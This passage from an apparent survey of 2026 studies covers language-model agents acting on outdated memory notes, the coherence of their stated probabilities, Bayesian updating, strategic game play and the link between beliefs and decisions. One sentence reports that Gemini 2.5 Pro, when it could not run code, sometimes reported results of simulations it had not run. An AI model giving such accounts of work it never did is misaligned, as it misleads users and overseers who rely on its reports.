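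Murshed also tested working memory systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, the accuracy of the final answers rose from 59.3 to 89.3 percent.

In the ERASE method, a language model edits related notes whenever new information arrives. With GLM-4.6 as the editor, 98 percent of final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-14B, however, deleted facts that the new information didn't concern, and the search then returned no version of 13.3 percent of the facts.

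*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) has a simulated agent cross a frozen lake, an 8-by-8 grid in which some squares are holes. The agent's notes describe every square as safe or dangerous, but some squares then change, so acting on an outdated note can be fatal. The agent receives the complete current grid along with the old notes, so the notes add no useful information.

In one version of the test, where about 14 percent of the notes had become wrong, GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4 percent of runs with the notes and 28.0 percent without them. Yet GPT-4o was good at identifying outdated notes in text when asked to. When a model removed suspect notes beforehand, the rate of falls dropped to 31.6 percent. Sun and Zhang found that removing exactly the right notes brought no significant further improvement, which suggests that the remaining falls came mostly from poor choices of route.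 Filtering also depends on the model noticing that a note conflicts with the current grid. When the grid was a picture instead of text, Qwen3.6-Plus detected outdated notes almost as well as before, but GPT-4o did much worse and GLM-5.1 missed nearly all of them.

### Stated probabilities and choices

An agent with up-to-date information still has to form consistent probabilities and choose accordingly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in the probabilities that three models gave for future events. They tested three requirements:

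- The probabilities of a complete set of alternatives must sum to 1.
- A film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95 percent than one of at least 90 percent.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

When Filbry and colleagues asked for each probability in a separate chat, more than half the sets of probabilities violated the requirement being tested, for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen2.5-32B also improved. In a single chat, the model can read its earlier answers and fit the next one to them. An agent that starts a new chat for each subtask can't do this unless it carries its earlier probabilities over.

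Filbry and colleagues also compared models' updates with exact conditionalization. In one test, models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, given all the probabilities they needed. Models that answered without reasoning ended up assigning the right protein much less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, the newer models were nearly exact. A harder version required computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the ideal when it could run code, but when it couldn't, it sometimes reported results of simulations it hadn't run.

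*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B turn probabilities into actions. In the paper's simplest game, the model and its opponent repeatedly choose A or B. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate. The model's best choice depends on this probability and the payoffs, as in the bridge example.

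One study used a simple statistical method, called a probe, to extract language models' estimates from their internal activity. For four of the five quantities studied across several games, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated. But the models used this information poorly. In about 95 percent of the simple games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. The probe may extract information that isn't the model's belief, but the models also made poor use of the probabilities they stated.

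Sobotka and colleagues found two other faults. The models favored whichever action was labeled A, so they were less likely to choose the best action when it was labeled B. Their updates also became too small as the game went on. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt partly reduced the preference for A but did not consistently raise payoffs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of many cases, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no question j, their model is

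$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. One stated probability was nearly as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. A model might have to act if the probability exceeds one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or consider a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. All three imply the same threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest ones. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge earlier work that found less agreement, including a 2025 paper by Pal and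 colleagues on models whose actions don't match their stated confidence.

The findings conflict less than they seem to once we compare the models and conditions:

| What has to fit together | Where it often failed | Where it mostly held |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of related events | Separate chats | One chat, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 4 31B |
| Updates and Bayes's rule | Answers without reasoning | Newer models with reasoning, or with code for hard problems |
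| Estimates and moves in games | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | GPT-5.4 mini with two possible actions, but not with three |
| Probabilities and decisions about one case | Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B | The strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra |

Smolin and Wilder's main test is also less demanding than Sobotka and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot always crosses when p is above 0.5, although the payoffs justify crossing only above 0.7. Its belief predicts its choices perfectly, so it would do well on the main test. But it makes the wrong choice whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and Sobotka and colleagues would count those choices as failures. The comparison of different ways to present a decision partly addresses this weakness, because it checks whether models use the threshold they were given.

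The models in these studies range from 2024 releases such as Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.6. The scores describe these models under the conditions tested. Stronger models have come out since and may score considerably higher.

Reasoning can also make a model's beliefs less stable from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A robot that reasoned from scratch at each junction might get p = 0.75 once and 0.65 another time from the same reports, and change its route without any new information. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their probabilities between conversations. This would prevent such reversals, but the agent would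 still have to recognize when new information made the record out of date.
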